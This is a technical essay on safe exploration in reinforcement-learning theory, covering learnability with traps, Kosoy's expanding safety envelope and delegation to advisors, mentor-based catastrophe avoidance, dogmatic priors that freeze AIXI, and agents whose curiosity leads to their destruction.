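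The limit is loose enough to cover practically every environment whose shortest description anyone could run to completion. Physical laws, the layout of a maze and a random password would then all count as input to the same short program. Nearly all realistic hypotheses would be grouped into one, which is the merging described in the objection. In the hoped-for bound, P would be a constant and the factor $2^{\eta K}$ would return for structured environments too.

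This is consistent with *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which reports that highly sophisticated strings exist but nobody can identify a specific one. The running time of their best programs grows faster than any computable function of their sophistication. Choosing a c smaller than the length of p₀ would block the construction, but that length depends on the programming language. As Vereshchagin and Shen note, complexity itself is defined only up to a bounded additive term, so the theory cannot resolve a one-bit difference such as the one between X and Y.

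A more promising fix is to restrict p's running time or form. Vereshchagin and Shen survey restricted kinds of description as one attempt to bring the theory closer to practice. An agent would need some restriction anyway to use the rule, because sophistication is uncomputable. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) adds that even approximating it means solving two linked optimization problems, one over possible models and one over ways to specify the string given a model.

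Even a perfect division between structure and random detail would not distinguish ignorance that is safe from ignorance that leads into a trap. Suppose a lock has a random 1,000-bit password, and a wrong attempt leads to reward 0 forever instead of a fresh start. The password is as random as it was when the agent could retry, so the division still treats it as chance and merges all the passwords into one hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, an agent that types any password has regret 0, just like the agent that could retry, but its chance of opening the lock is $2^{-1000}$.

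## Safe starting policies and mentors

The existence of a safe policy is arguably a circular explanation of why some classes with traps are learnable. Any policy family that learns a class has to avoid the traps of whichever hypothesis is true, so every learnable class has a safe policy, namely the one that learns it.

The charge is correct but limited. The lack of a safe policy can make a class unlearnable, as with the two buttons, but a class can also have a safe policy and still be unlearnable, as with the room with two unmarked doors. Requiring the safe policy to also find out enough to act well would only restate the definition of learnability.

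The claim becomes informative when it includes a condition on the policy that learnability does not already imply, such as that the policy is simple to compute or that the designers know it before the agent starts. These conditions matter in the worlds built from logical formulas, for which checking learnability is NP-hard. If a formula with 1,000 variables has a satisfying assignment, entering that assignment is safe in all of those worlds, but someone who doesn't know it may have to search through $2^{1000}$ candidates to find it. By contrast, anyone can write down the policy "stay in the room", and whether it is safe under every hypothesis is a substantive question.

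There are several places such a base policy could come from. The hypotheses may agree that certain actions are safe, or a person who knows the traps may be available to help. (Physics might also supply one, if locality and thermodynamics keep most small actions harmless.)

### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" starts from the actions on which the hypotheses agree. The hypotheses are a finite list of finite Markov decision processes with the same states and actions. Each hypothesis comes with a set F of state-action pairs, all of which must be safe under that hypothesis. F must also contain at least one Blackwell-optimal action for every state, one that is best at every γ close enough to 1. The simplest choice is to put all safe actions in F.

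The agent proceeds in rounds:

1. It lists the pairs that are in F under every hypothesis it still considers possible.
2. It moves around by choosing at random among the listed actions. If it reaches a state with no listed action, the procedure has failed. (In Kosoy's description, the agent "explodes".)
3. Sooner or later it settles in a set of states that it never leaves. It learns the transition probabilities of the actions it uses there, and drops every hypothesis that disagrees with them.
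4. With fewer hypotheses left, more pairs may be in F under all of them, so it makes a new list and goes back to step 2.

The agent stops when a round adds nothing new. The safe actions it has by then may or may not be enough to find an optimal policy.

Here is a made-up example with five states. A rover starts on a flat, where it earns 1/2 per step. Next to the flat is a patch of gravel and above it is a ledge, and both earn 0. Two paths lead on from the ledge. The remaining states are a plateau, which earns 1 forever, and a ravine, which earns 0 forever. The rover has three hypotheses:

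- **Loose:** the soil is loose, and both the climb to the ledge and the two paths end in the ravine.
- **Left:** the soil is firm, so the climb is safe. The left path leads to the plateau, and the right path is icy and ends in the ravine.
- **Right:** the same, with the two paths swapped.

The rover can drive onto the gravel to test its grip. Each attempt to return to the flat succeeds with probability 0.9 on firm soil and 0.5 on loose soil. On the ledge, the rover can try the first metre of the left path. If the path is good, the rover returns to the ledge. If the path is icy, the rover slides down to the flat half the time, and on loose soil it always does.

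Suppose "Left" is true. The rounds then go as follows:

| Round | Hypotheses left | Newly listed actions | Where the rover settles | What it learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Loose, Left, Right | stay on the flat, test the grip, try the first metre | flat and gravel | the soil is firm |
| 2 | Left, Right | climb | ledge | the left path is good |
| 3 | Left | take the left path | plateau | nothing more to learn |

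The procedure also works under the other hypotheses. If the soil is loose, the rover learns this in round 1, and staying on the flat is then optimal.

Now suppose the gravel gives the same grip on both kinds of soil. Round 1 then rules out nothing, climbing never gets onto the list, and the rover stays around the flat forever. If the soil is firm, its regret is at least 1/2. No other policy can learn this class either, because the rover can find out whether climbing is safe only by climbing.

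The envelope can also fail on a class that another policy could learn. Suppose the soil is certainly firm, the rover cannot try the first metre of a path, and there is no way back down from the ledge. Meltwater from the left path runs onto the gravel, so the rover can now find out whether that path is icy by testing its grip there. Climbing is safe under both remaining hypotheses, since a rover that knew the good path would climb at once. It is also the only Blackwell-optimal action on the flat, so F has to contain it. But a rover that picks at random among staying, testing and climbing tests its grip only once on average before it climbs. After that it can't return to the gravel to test again, and no action on the ledge is safe under both hypotheses. A rover that tested its grip many times before climbing would learn both worlds.

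### What is easy to decide and what is open

The envelope is rigid but easy to check. Kosoy argues that the time needed to decide whether the procedure succeeds is polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses. In the first round, the agent's movement under any one hypothesis is a random walk with fixed probabilities. The sets of states where such a walk can settle never overlap, so there are no more of them than there are states. They could overlap in later rounds, but she argues that the check can limit how many it tracks by merging overlapping sets, because merging only removes outcomes that are better than the ones that remain.

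If the envelope succeeds under every hypothesis in a finite class, the sufficient condition for safe exploration implies that the class is learnable. The agent can end each round after a finite number of steps, and with enough steps it will rarely misjudge a transition probability. For example, after 100 attempts to leave the gravel, the rover's chance of confusing firm soil with loose soil is below 0.0004.

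Kosoy leaves open what regret bounds one can prove for such classes. She also asks what to do when the envelope fails on the full list, and suggests looking for the subset of hypotheses with the largest total probability on which it succeeds. She speculates that finding this subset is too hard but that finding one with nearly as much probability is feasible, by analogy with problems covered by the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim about the limits of fast approximation. An agent that relied on such a subset might discover that the truth lies outside it, perhaps by falling into a trap. It should still avoid further traps, but she has not yet made this requirement precise.

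She also wants to apply the method to mistakes that lose a lot of reward but can be reversed. Most regret bounds contain a quantity, such as the diameter, that reflects the worst possible mistake anywhere in the environment. An agent might never come close to making that mistake if it assumes the best about whatever it can check with little loss of reward and the worst about whatever would take a large loss to check. Its regret bound would then not need to depend on that mistake.

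### Delegating to an advisor

If an agent knows no safe action of its own but has a good mentor, always asking the mentor is a safe policy. In the two-button worlds, suppose the agent has an extra action, asking, which lets a mentor press a button for it. If the mentor presses A in world X and B in world Y, an agent that asks at the first step has no regret in either world. The pair is now learnable because each hypothesis describes both a world and how the mentor behaves in it.

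In her 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy develops this idea for a finite number of hypotheses about a finite Markov decision process. When the agent delegates to an advisor, it sees the advisor's action and the resulting state. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, it takes only safe actions and takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability above ε.

A sane advisor can be very inefficient. Suppose there are ten levers, and only one gives a reward, which is 1. None of the levers is a trap, so an advisor who pulls them at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. Its average reward is 0.1 per step, so an agent that always delegates to it has a regret of 0.9. Always delegating keeps the agent out of traps, but to get low regret it has to learn when to stop delegating.

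The room with a single unlabelled door shows how the agent can learn from such an advisor. Suppose that in the garden world the advisor opens the door with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays, while in the pit world it always stays. The agent would like to open the door but can't be sure that the advisor ever would, so it delegates. If the advisor opens the door, the agent learns that it is in the garden world. If the advisor stays 44 times in a row, the probability of the garden world drops from 1/2 to below 0.01. With a threshold of η = 0.01, the agent then drops that hypothesis and stays in the room for good. In the garden world, the agent makes this mistake with probability 0.0097, which adds about 0.005 to the regret. Without the advisor, no policy could learn this pair of worlds.

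The general argument bounds the number of delegations by limiting how much information the agent can gain. The agent delegates when its remaining hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor would ever take the action it wants. Each of these hypotheses has probability at least η, so watching the advisor yields, on average, an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The agent also sometimes delegates because no action is safe under every remaining hypothesis, and a similar estimate holds in that case. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent can gain at most ln N nats of information on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

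When γ is close enough to 1, the regret under each of the N hypotheses is below

$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{\mathfrak{t}}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, |𝒜| is the number of actions and $\bar{\mathfrak{t}}$ is the average, over the hypotheses, of the quantity 𝔱 that measures how costly a non-fatal error can be. The number of delegations grows roughly like the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many. Kosoy measures this regret against the best policy for the true environment, so a patient agent ends up doing better than a mediocre advisor.

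The bound is numerically weak. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, $\bar{\mathfrak{t}}$ = 5 and C = 1, it falls below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds about two trillion steps. The bound is an upper limit from a general proof, so the algorithm may do much better in practice.

### Two worlds that look alike until it is too late

The guarantee depends on the environment having finitely many states. Kosoy constructed a pair of environments with infinitely many states in which a sane advisor doesn't help.

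The agent has three actions: a, b and "commit". It gets no reward until it first commits, at step τ. From then until step 2τ, world 1 gives reward 1 at each step with probability equal to the share of a among the actions before τ. World 2 does the same with the share of b. After step 2τ, neither world gives any reward. The environment has to store how many times the agent took each action, and these counts can grow without limit.

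To find the best policy, write the commitment time as x horizons, so that τ = x/(1−γ), and let f be the share of right actions. When γ is close to 1, the agent's value is approximately

$$f\left(e^{-x}-e^{-2x}\right).$$

The maximum is 1/4, reached at f = 1 and x = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. So the best policy in world 1 takes action a for about 0.69 horizons and then commits.

The advisor knows when to commit, given what has happened so far, but before that it tosses a fair coin between a and b. Kosoy's definition of sanity for general environments allows this. It requires the advisor to take a best action with probability at least ε, and limits the probability of any other action to

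$$e^{-\beta\left(V^*(h)-Q^*(h,a)\right)},$$

where β grows as γ goes to 1, but more slowly than 1/(1−γ). An action with a constant gap becomes extremely unlikely, while one with a gap of order 1−γ is hardly restricted. Each wrong choice between a and b costs about one step of reward, so it falls in the permitted range. But the advisor makes such a choice half the time over a whole horizon, and by the identity that expresses regret as a sum of gaps, these small losses add up. An advisor like this earns at most 1/8, half of what is attainable.

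The agent can't do what the advisor fails to do, because it doesn't know which letter is right and observes the same thing in both worlds until it commits. The advisors also behave identically for the first 0.69 horizons, since an advisor whose history includes wrong actions waits even longer, to raise the share of right ones. An agent that spends this whole period on a can get 1/4 in world 1, but at most about 0.094 in world 2. Dividing the period between a and b lowers the total across the two worlds. For any policy, the two regrets add up to at least about 0.156, so the larger is at least 0.078 in the limit as γ goes to 1.

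Kosoy considers ruling out advisors whose losses are small but far in the future, but suspects this would demand too much of advisors. She still expects the theory to extend well beyond finite Markov decision processes, for example to finite environments whose state the agent only partly observes.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's algorithm also needs a list of hypotheses and must compute their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace both requirements with a rule about similarity. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either acts or asks a mentor to show it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe on input x at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent never observes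 these payoffs. It aims to maximize their product, which is the chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe.

The product of an agent's per-step probabilities of avoiding catastrophe can be tiny even when their average is high. If the agent avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 at each of 10,000 steps, the average is 0.99, but the product, which is its chance of reaching the end, is about $2\times10^{-44}$.

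The similarity rule, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and L is a constant that the agent need not know. In words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe here as what the mentor would do here. The paper's follow-up gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably call for the same treatment.

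Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1 as the number of steps T grows, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Regret here means the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. For the proof, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one.

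For example, suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, where it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each causes a catastrophe with probability 1/40,000 on average, so the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 1. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so much less likely to cause a catastrophe that even an agent that always guessed would avoid one with probability 0.88.

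### Rates

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which bounds the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "take action 1 above some cutoff" have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

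The algorithm uses a standard method to predict what the mentor would do. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weights of the policies that were wrong. Before acting, the agent also looks for an earlier, similar input on which the mentor took the action it is about to take, and asks for help if there is none. The prediction method keeps wrong predictions rare, and the check keeps the harm from each one small, because the mentor must have chosen the same action in a similar situation.

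With the distance threshold tuned to T, the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms. As T grows, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor therefore goes to 0, as does the share of steps on which it asks a question. An earlier version of the paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), mostly assumed an optimal mentor and inputs drawn independently from one distribution. The later version drops both assumptions.

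In this model, someone else chooses the inputs, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and ordinary rewards. Local generalization now applies to transitions. If the agent in state s takes the mentor's action for a nearby state s′ instead of the mentor's action for s, the probability of any set of next states changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that ends up in hell while the mentor reaches heaven therefore adds to its regret at every later step.

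In the proof, each wrong action has a small chance of leading the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone, where it could lose at most the reward of all T steps. For n = 1 and T = 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks the mentor about a million times and takes about 100 wrong actions. Each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverting it, so the total chance is at most 1%, and the agent loses at most about 1% of the possible reward.

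In general, both the average regret and the share of steps with a question shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. This becomes very slow as the dimension grows:

| Dimension n | Share of steps with a question when T is a million | T needed for a share of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

This is because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples from the mentor. The paper suggests giving the agent a set of examples in advance. It also lists as a limitation that the agent has to measure distances between states perfectly. That amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

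In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. Abstaining is a base policy that avoids irreparable harm but, like staying in the room forever, doesn't earn what acting could. A cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret when inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible.

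### What the mentor has to know

These guarantees measure regret against different baselines. Suppose the mentor in the garden world never opens the door. An agent that copies it has a regret of 0 in the sense of Plaut and colleagues, but a regret of 1/2 against the best policy. The agent could never discover this difference, because it learns only from the mentor's actions and never sees a reward. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, but only because in every state the advisor has some chance of taking a best action, and the agent has a finite list of hypotheses to test.

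Learnability compares the agent with the best policy, so it requires a mentor who knows the traps and at least sometimes acts optimally. An agent can match a mentor who does neither, but it is then guaranteed to do only as well as that mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that their bound becomes trivial if the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They think a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

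The mentor also has to be competent in situations that the agent creates. Kosoy's definition of sanity covers every state, including those the advisor would never have entered by itself. A surgeon who is excellent at complete operations might not know what to do if a machine started an operation in an unusual way and handed it over halfway through.

Both approaches also treat the mentor as a fixed policy that depends only on the current state or input, but real mentors have memory. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, traps are especially acute when other agents are involved, because an agent whose memory cannot be erased makes the environment irreversible. For example, asking questions is a trap if too many pointless ones make the mentor stop paying attention for good.

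Finally, the agent's assumptions about the mentor have to be true. In the two-button worlds, asking solved the problem because the class contained only worlds where the mentor presses the good button. Suppose we add a hypothesis in which B is the good button but the mentor presses A. Until the first press, this world looks exactly like world X, and the mentor would press A in both. So for any policy, the regrets in these two worlds add up to 1, as they did without a mentor.

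## How broad a learnable class can be

Adding one world where the mentor presses the wrong button made the two-button class unlearnable again. An agent meant for the real world needs a broad class, because a narrow one is unlikely to contain anything like the real world. But each hypothesis added to the class is another world in which the agent must avoid fatal mistakes.

### From bandits to all computable worlds

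Bandits form a narrow class, in which each action has fixed odds and always stays available. With K arms, an agent can pull each arm n times and then keep to the one with the best average. The trial pulls reduce the agent's value by at most Kn(1−γ), and the averages are typically within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the true values. If n grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-2/3}$, both this loss and the estimation error go to 0 as γ → 1, at a rate that does not depend on the odds, so the class of all K-armed bandits is uniformly learnable.

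A much broader class consists of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only some features of the current state. A POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second with probability 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that every class of communicating POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable. No action in such an environment is a trap, because the agent can always return to its earlier state in a finite time on average. But the full class is not uniformly learnable, since it includes the locks of every length.

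This class excludes environments where the agent can die, because a dead agent can't return to any state in which it is alive, so these environments are not communicating. It also excludes environments with harmless permanent changes, such as a candle burning down. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests a way to include some of these. She notes that an agent that only predicts a sequence can cope with infinitely many states and irreversible transitions, because its predictions don't affect the sequence. Her "foreground MDPs" therefore divide the world into a background that the agent cannot influence and a foreground that it can. Only the foreground would have to be reversible. This would admit a candle that burns down whatever the agent does, but not a cliff that the agent can jump off.

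AIXI's class of all computable environments is too broad to be learnable because it contains the two-button pair. AIXI therefore has no regret bound over its own class, even with unlimited computing power.

There is no broadest learnable class between these ends. Worlds X and Y are each learnable alone, but no class that contains both is learnable. Some learnable classes, however, can't be extended. We can build one by going through a list of all computable environments and keeping each one only if it forms a learnable class together with those already kept. Every finite subset of the result is learnable, so by the theorem on countable classes the whole result is learnable too. Adding any of the rejected environments would make it unlearnable. If X comes before Y in the list, the class keeps X and rejects Y, and the reverse order gives a different class. Nobody could carry out this procedure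 in practice, since checking even a list of small environments is NP-hard, but it shows that anyone who wants a broad learnable class has to choose which worlds to give up. Kosoy points out that treating the two buttons alike means giving up both X and Y.

### How one more hypothesis can forbid an action

In the earlier room with two unmarked doors, the agent earns 1/2 per step by staying and can inspect the doors safely. This class is learnable, but it stops being learnable if we add a world where neither door is good and the first inspection sets off an alarm that leaves the agent with reward 0 forever. An agent that never inspects has regrets in the original two worlds that add up to 1, while an agent that inspects at once has a regret of 1/2 in the new world. The best compromise is to toss a coin to decide whether to inspect at once or stay forever. Its regret approaches 1/4 in each of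 the three worlds as γ goes to 1.

The new hypothesis has this effect even without any evidence for it, because learnability requires low regret in every member of the class. For a Bayesian agent, the hypothesis's weight also matters. Suppose an agent's routine earns v per step, and the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis that lifting its left arm leads to reward 0 forever. Lifting the arm is worth at most 1 − w, so the agent will not do it if v is greater than 1 − w. With v = 0.9 and w = 0.15, it keeps its arm down even if, under every other hypothesis, lifting it would give reward 1 forever.

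Kosoy uses this example and calls the problem "Bayesian paranoia". A rule like "lifting the left arm leads to hell" is simple, so a simplicity prior gives it noticeable weight. If the hypotheses differ only in what happens when the arm goes up, an agent that keeps it down never gets evidence against the dangerous one, and w stays at 0.15. More patience doesn't help, because the comparison between v and 1 − w does not involve γ.

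### Priors that freeze an agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turn this into a general construction. Take any computable policy π, any mixture ξ that gives positive weight to all computable environments, and any ε > 0. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

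$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1+ε). Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. As long as π has an expected value above ε, the only optimal action is the one that π prescribes. With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent will keep following a π worth only 0.02, because departing from it is worth less than 0.01.

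Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. The name is confusing here because ξ′ gives every computable environment positive probability, so it is non-dogmatic in the sense used earlier. The theorem about non-dogmatic priors does not apply to this case, because it covers only learnable classes.

The effects are severe even in easy environments. A suitable dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine with a nonzero average payout, or in any loop that earns something. In a bit-prediction task, such a prior can make AIXI predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

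The construction requires π to be computable and to keep earning more than ε, and it lets an adversary choose the prior. The last assumption is the easiest to question, but a bad prior need not look strange. AIXI's prior depends on which universal programming language is chosen, and a language in which the environment ν has a very short program gives ν more weight. With ε = 0.01, programs written for the original language need only 7 extra bits to run in the new one. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but they report that an attempt to define a natural one failed.

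They give two exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next step succeeds at predicting bits, because threats about later steps don't affect its choices. Bayes-optimal agents also learn in the class of all ergodic Markov decision processes, where agents can recover from mistakes, provided their effective horizon grows without limit.

The first proof adds a copy of the whole mixture to the class. A later version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) needs only a counterpart for each environment, which behaves the same while the agent follows π but gives lower rewards after any departure from it. Broad classes contain these counterparts, but a class of bandits does not, because a bandit's rewards don't depend on which arms the agent pulled earlier.

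### Exploring until something breaks

The usual remedy for a frozen agent is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, recommends adding a component such as Thompson sampling to AIXI. This can make the agent asymptotically optimal, meaning it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. But exploring that much is dangerous in a class as broad as AIXI's.

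In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that its shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognizable kind of situation in which acting in a fixed way for k steps would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself.

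Such an agent has to open a door that might lead to reward 1 forever, and for the same reason it can never stop trying a reckless manoeuvre. However often the manoeuvre has failed, some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen and gives reward 1 forever after the next attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

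This argument assumes that, in the true environment, no way of acting brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Otherwise, an agent already getting nearly the highest possible reward would have no reason to explore further. They add that the results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report that no agent can meet the strong standard. Leike and colleagues take this result to apply only to deterministic agents. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard under ordinary discounting by exploring with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They also prove a version of the "try everything" lemma for the weaker standard, which requires only that the average shortfall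 go to 0.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an algorithm that assumes every state can be reached again can fail completely when the assumption is false, because it ignores the possibility of irreversible mistakes. By contrast, an algorithm that assumes one kind of noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is of another kind.

A learnable class doesn't require this kind of exploration, because some family of policies does well in every environment in the class while avoiding the true environment's traps. In the class of all computable environments, no agent can both avoid the traps and find every treasure. Leike and Hutter's agent misses the treasures because it stays where it is. The agents that Cohen and colleagues study explore to find them, and eventually die.

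### The case for optimism

An optimistic agent treats the unknown as promising until it learns otherwise. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) defines one for a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent follows the best policy for the environment in which it could earn the most, so it will try an untested action if that might lead to a better reward. It switches to another environment only when an observation contradicts the current one. Each switch rules out at least one environment, so the agent switches only finitely many times and eventually acts optimally from whatever state it has reached.

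The guarantee does not cover where the agent is by then. In the room with the truthful label, the optimist assumes that it is in the garden world, because that world offers the highest possible reward, 1. It opens the door without reading the label and has a regret of 1/2 in the pit world, so it does not learn the class, even though the class is learnable.

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent falls short of the optimum by more than a given amount. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound for m environments and a shortfall of ε is

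$$\frac{m\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For ten environments and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 horizons. Regret mostly depends on the first few horizons, so the bound doesn't usefully limit regret. For random environments, the agent drops any hypothesis that explains the data much worse than the best alternative, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Kosoy is not convinced by this formalism but thinks some optimism is built into our idea of rationality. When scientists first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions, they arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world. They had few other ways to make progress, and the experiments turned out well. She says the first physics experiment that anyone seriously worried about was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, unless we count Edward Teller's suggestion during the Manhattan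 Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. By then physicists knew enough to identify a specific danger.

This suggests a rule between paranoia and recklessness, which is to ignore dangers that are merely conceivable and take seriously those that existing knowledge gives specific reason to expect. The historical record is weaker evidence for this rule than it appears, because if an early experiment had destroyed the world, nobody would be alive to record it. The rule also assumes that a danger becomes known before anyone encounters it. Kosoy notes that this is an assumption about the prior as a whole and may amount to little more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

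### When the true world is outside the class

Narrowing the class makes it easier to learn, but a regret bound then covers fewer worlds. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly a learner can behave in a world that its class leaves out. Suppose a good action gives reward 1 and a bad one gives 0, whatever the agent observes. The agent sees a bit at each step, and its class contains only bandits. Its policy is to take the bad action as long as the bits alternate (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and to take the good action forever after the first exception.

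In a bandit where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the policy takes the bad action twice on average. The average is at most 2.2 in every bandit, so the regret is at most 2.2(1−γ), and the policy learns the class uniformly. But in a world where the bits alternate, the agent takes the bad action forever and has a regret of 1. Neither the class nor this world contains a trap, and the agent could have switched to the good action at any step.

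The same essay shows that a little noise in the sequence doesn't solve the problem, since a policy can respond badly to any sequence that mostly alternates and still learn every bandit. A broader class has the same problem with other sequences. Communicating POMDPs include a world with alternating bits, but none of them gives much probability to a sequence with a 1 at every square-free number (one that no square above 1 divides) and a 0 everywhere else. A policy can learn that whole class and still take the bad action in response to this sequence. A truly random sequence would hardly matter, since the agent would be very unlikely to encounter it. The danger comes from regular sequences that the real world might well produce but to which every hypothesis assigns almost no probability.

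A bandit learner's policy avoids the traps of every hypothesis only because the hypotheses contain none. If the real world does have traps, the harm can be permanent, because the learner has to try every arm to find the best one, even if one arm is jumping off a cliff.

A policy that is Bayes-optimal for some prior is less likely to have such an arbitrary flaw, but it can still fail. In the essay's example, the observations spell out a message in Morse code with a promise of a long run of rewards if the agent first takes the bad action for a while. Under a suitable prior, only the hypothesis in which the message is true predicted it, so the agent complies. The rewards never come, a new message arrives with an apology and a bigger promise, and the agent complies again. This repeats for a fixed share of the agent's horizon, so its regret doesn't vanish.

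A simplicity prior may offer some protection. The essay cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff's predictor, which uses such a prior, learns that every second bit is a 1 even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. Whether a reward-maximizing agent would be as hard to fool is an open question.

### Why the true world is usually outside

Brittany Gelb argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that a realistic agent's class will never contain the true world. She gives two reasons, complexity and what she calls irreflexivity, which means that an agent can't specify a hypothesis computationally more complex than itself. The real world contains the agent, along with other agents that may be modelling it, so an exact model of the world would have to be more complex than the agent.

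Sometimes a wrong class is good enough. Suppose an agent assumes that a sequence comes from tossing a coin with an unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h+1)/(n+2). If the results alternate, this probability settles at 1/2, and no other fixed bias would predict the sequence better. Gelb's second sequence has one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, so the agent's probability of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each run, the agent favours the side that has just been coming up, so if it bets on the likelier side, it loses through the first third of the next run.

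In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that an agent can learn that a hypothesis is true without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the agent can ask about a network in which all n points are connected to each other, and the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply accepted the point but called it mostly immaterial, because it is very unlikely that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The designers want the agent to learn because they don't have such a description.

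### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a newer theory Kosoy helped develop, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. A hypothesis, called a law, gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a law might specify that touching the stove always burns and leave everything else open. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected value across the distributions the law permits, as if an opponent called Murphy were choosing among them. Regret under a law is the best attainable worst-case value minus the policy's worst-case value.

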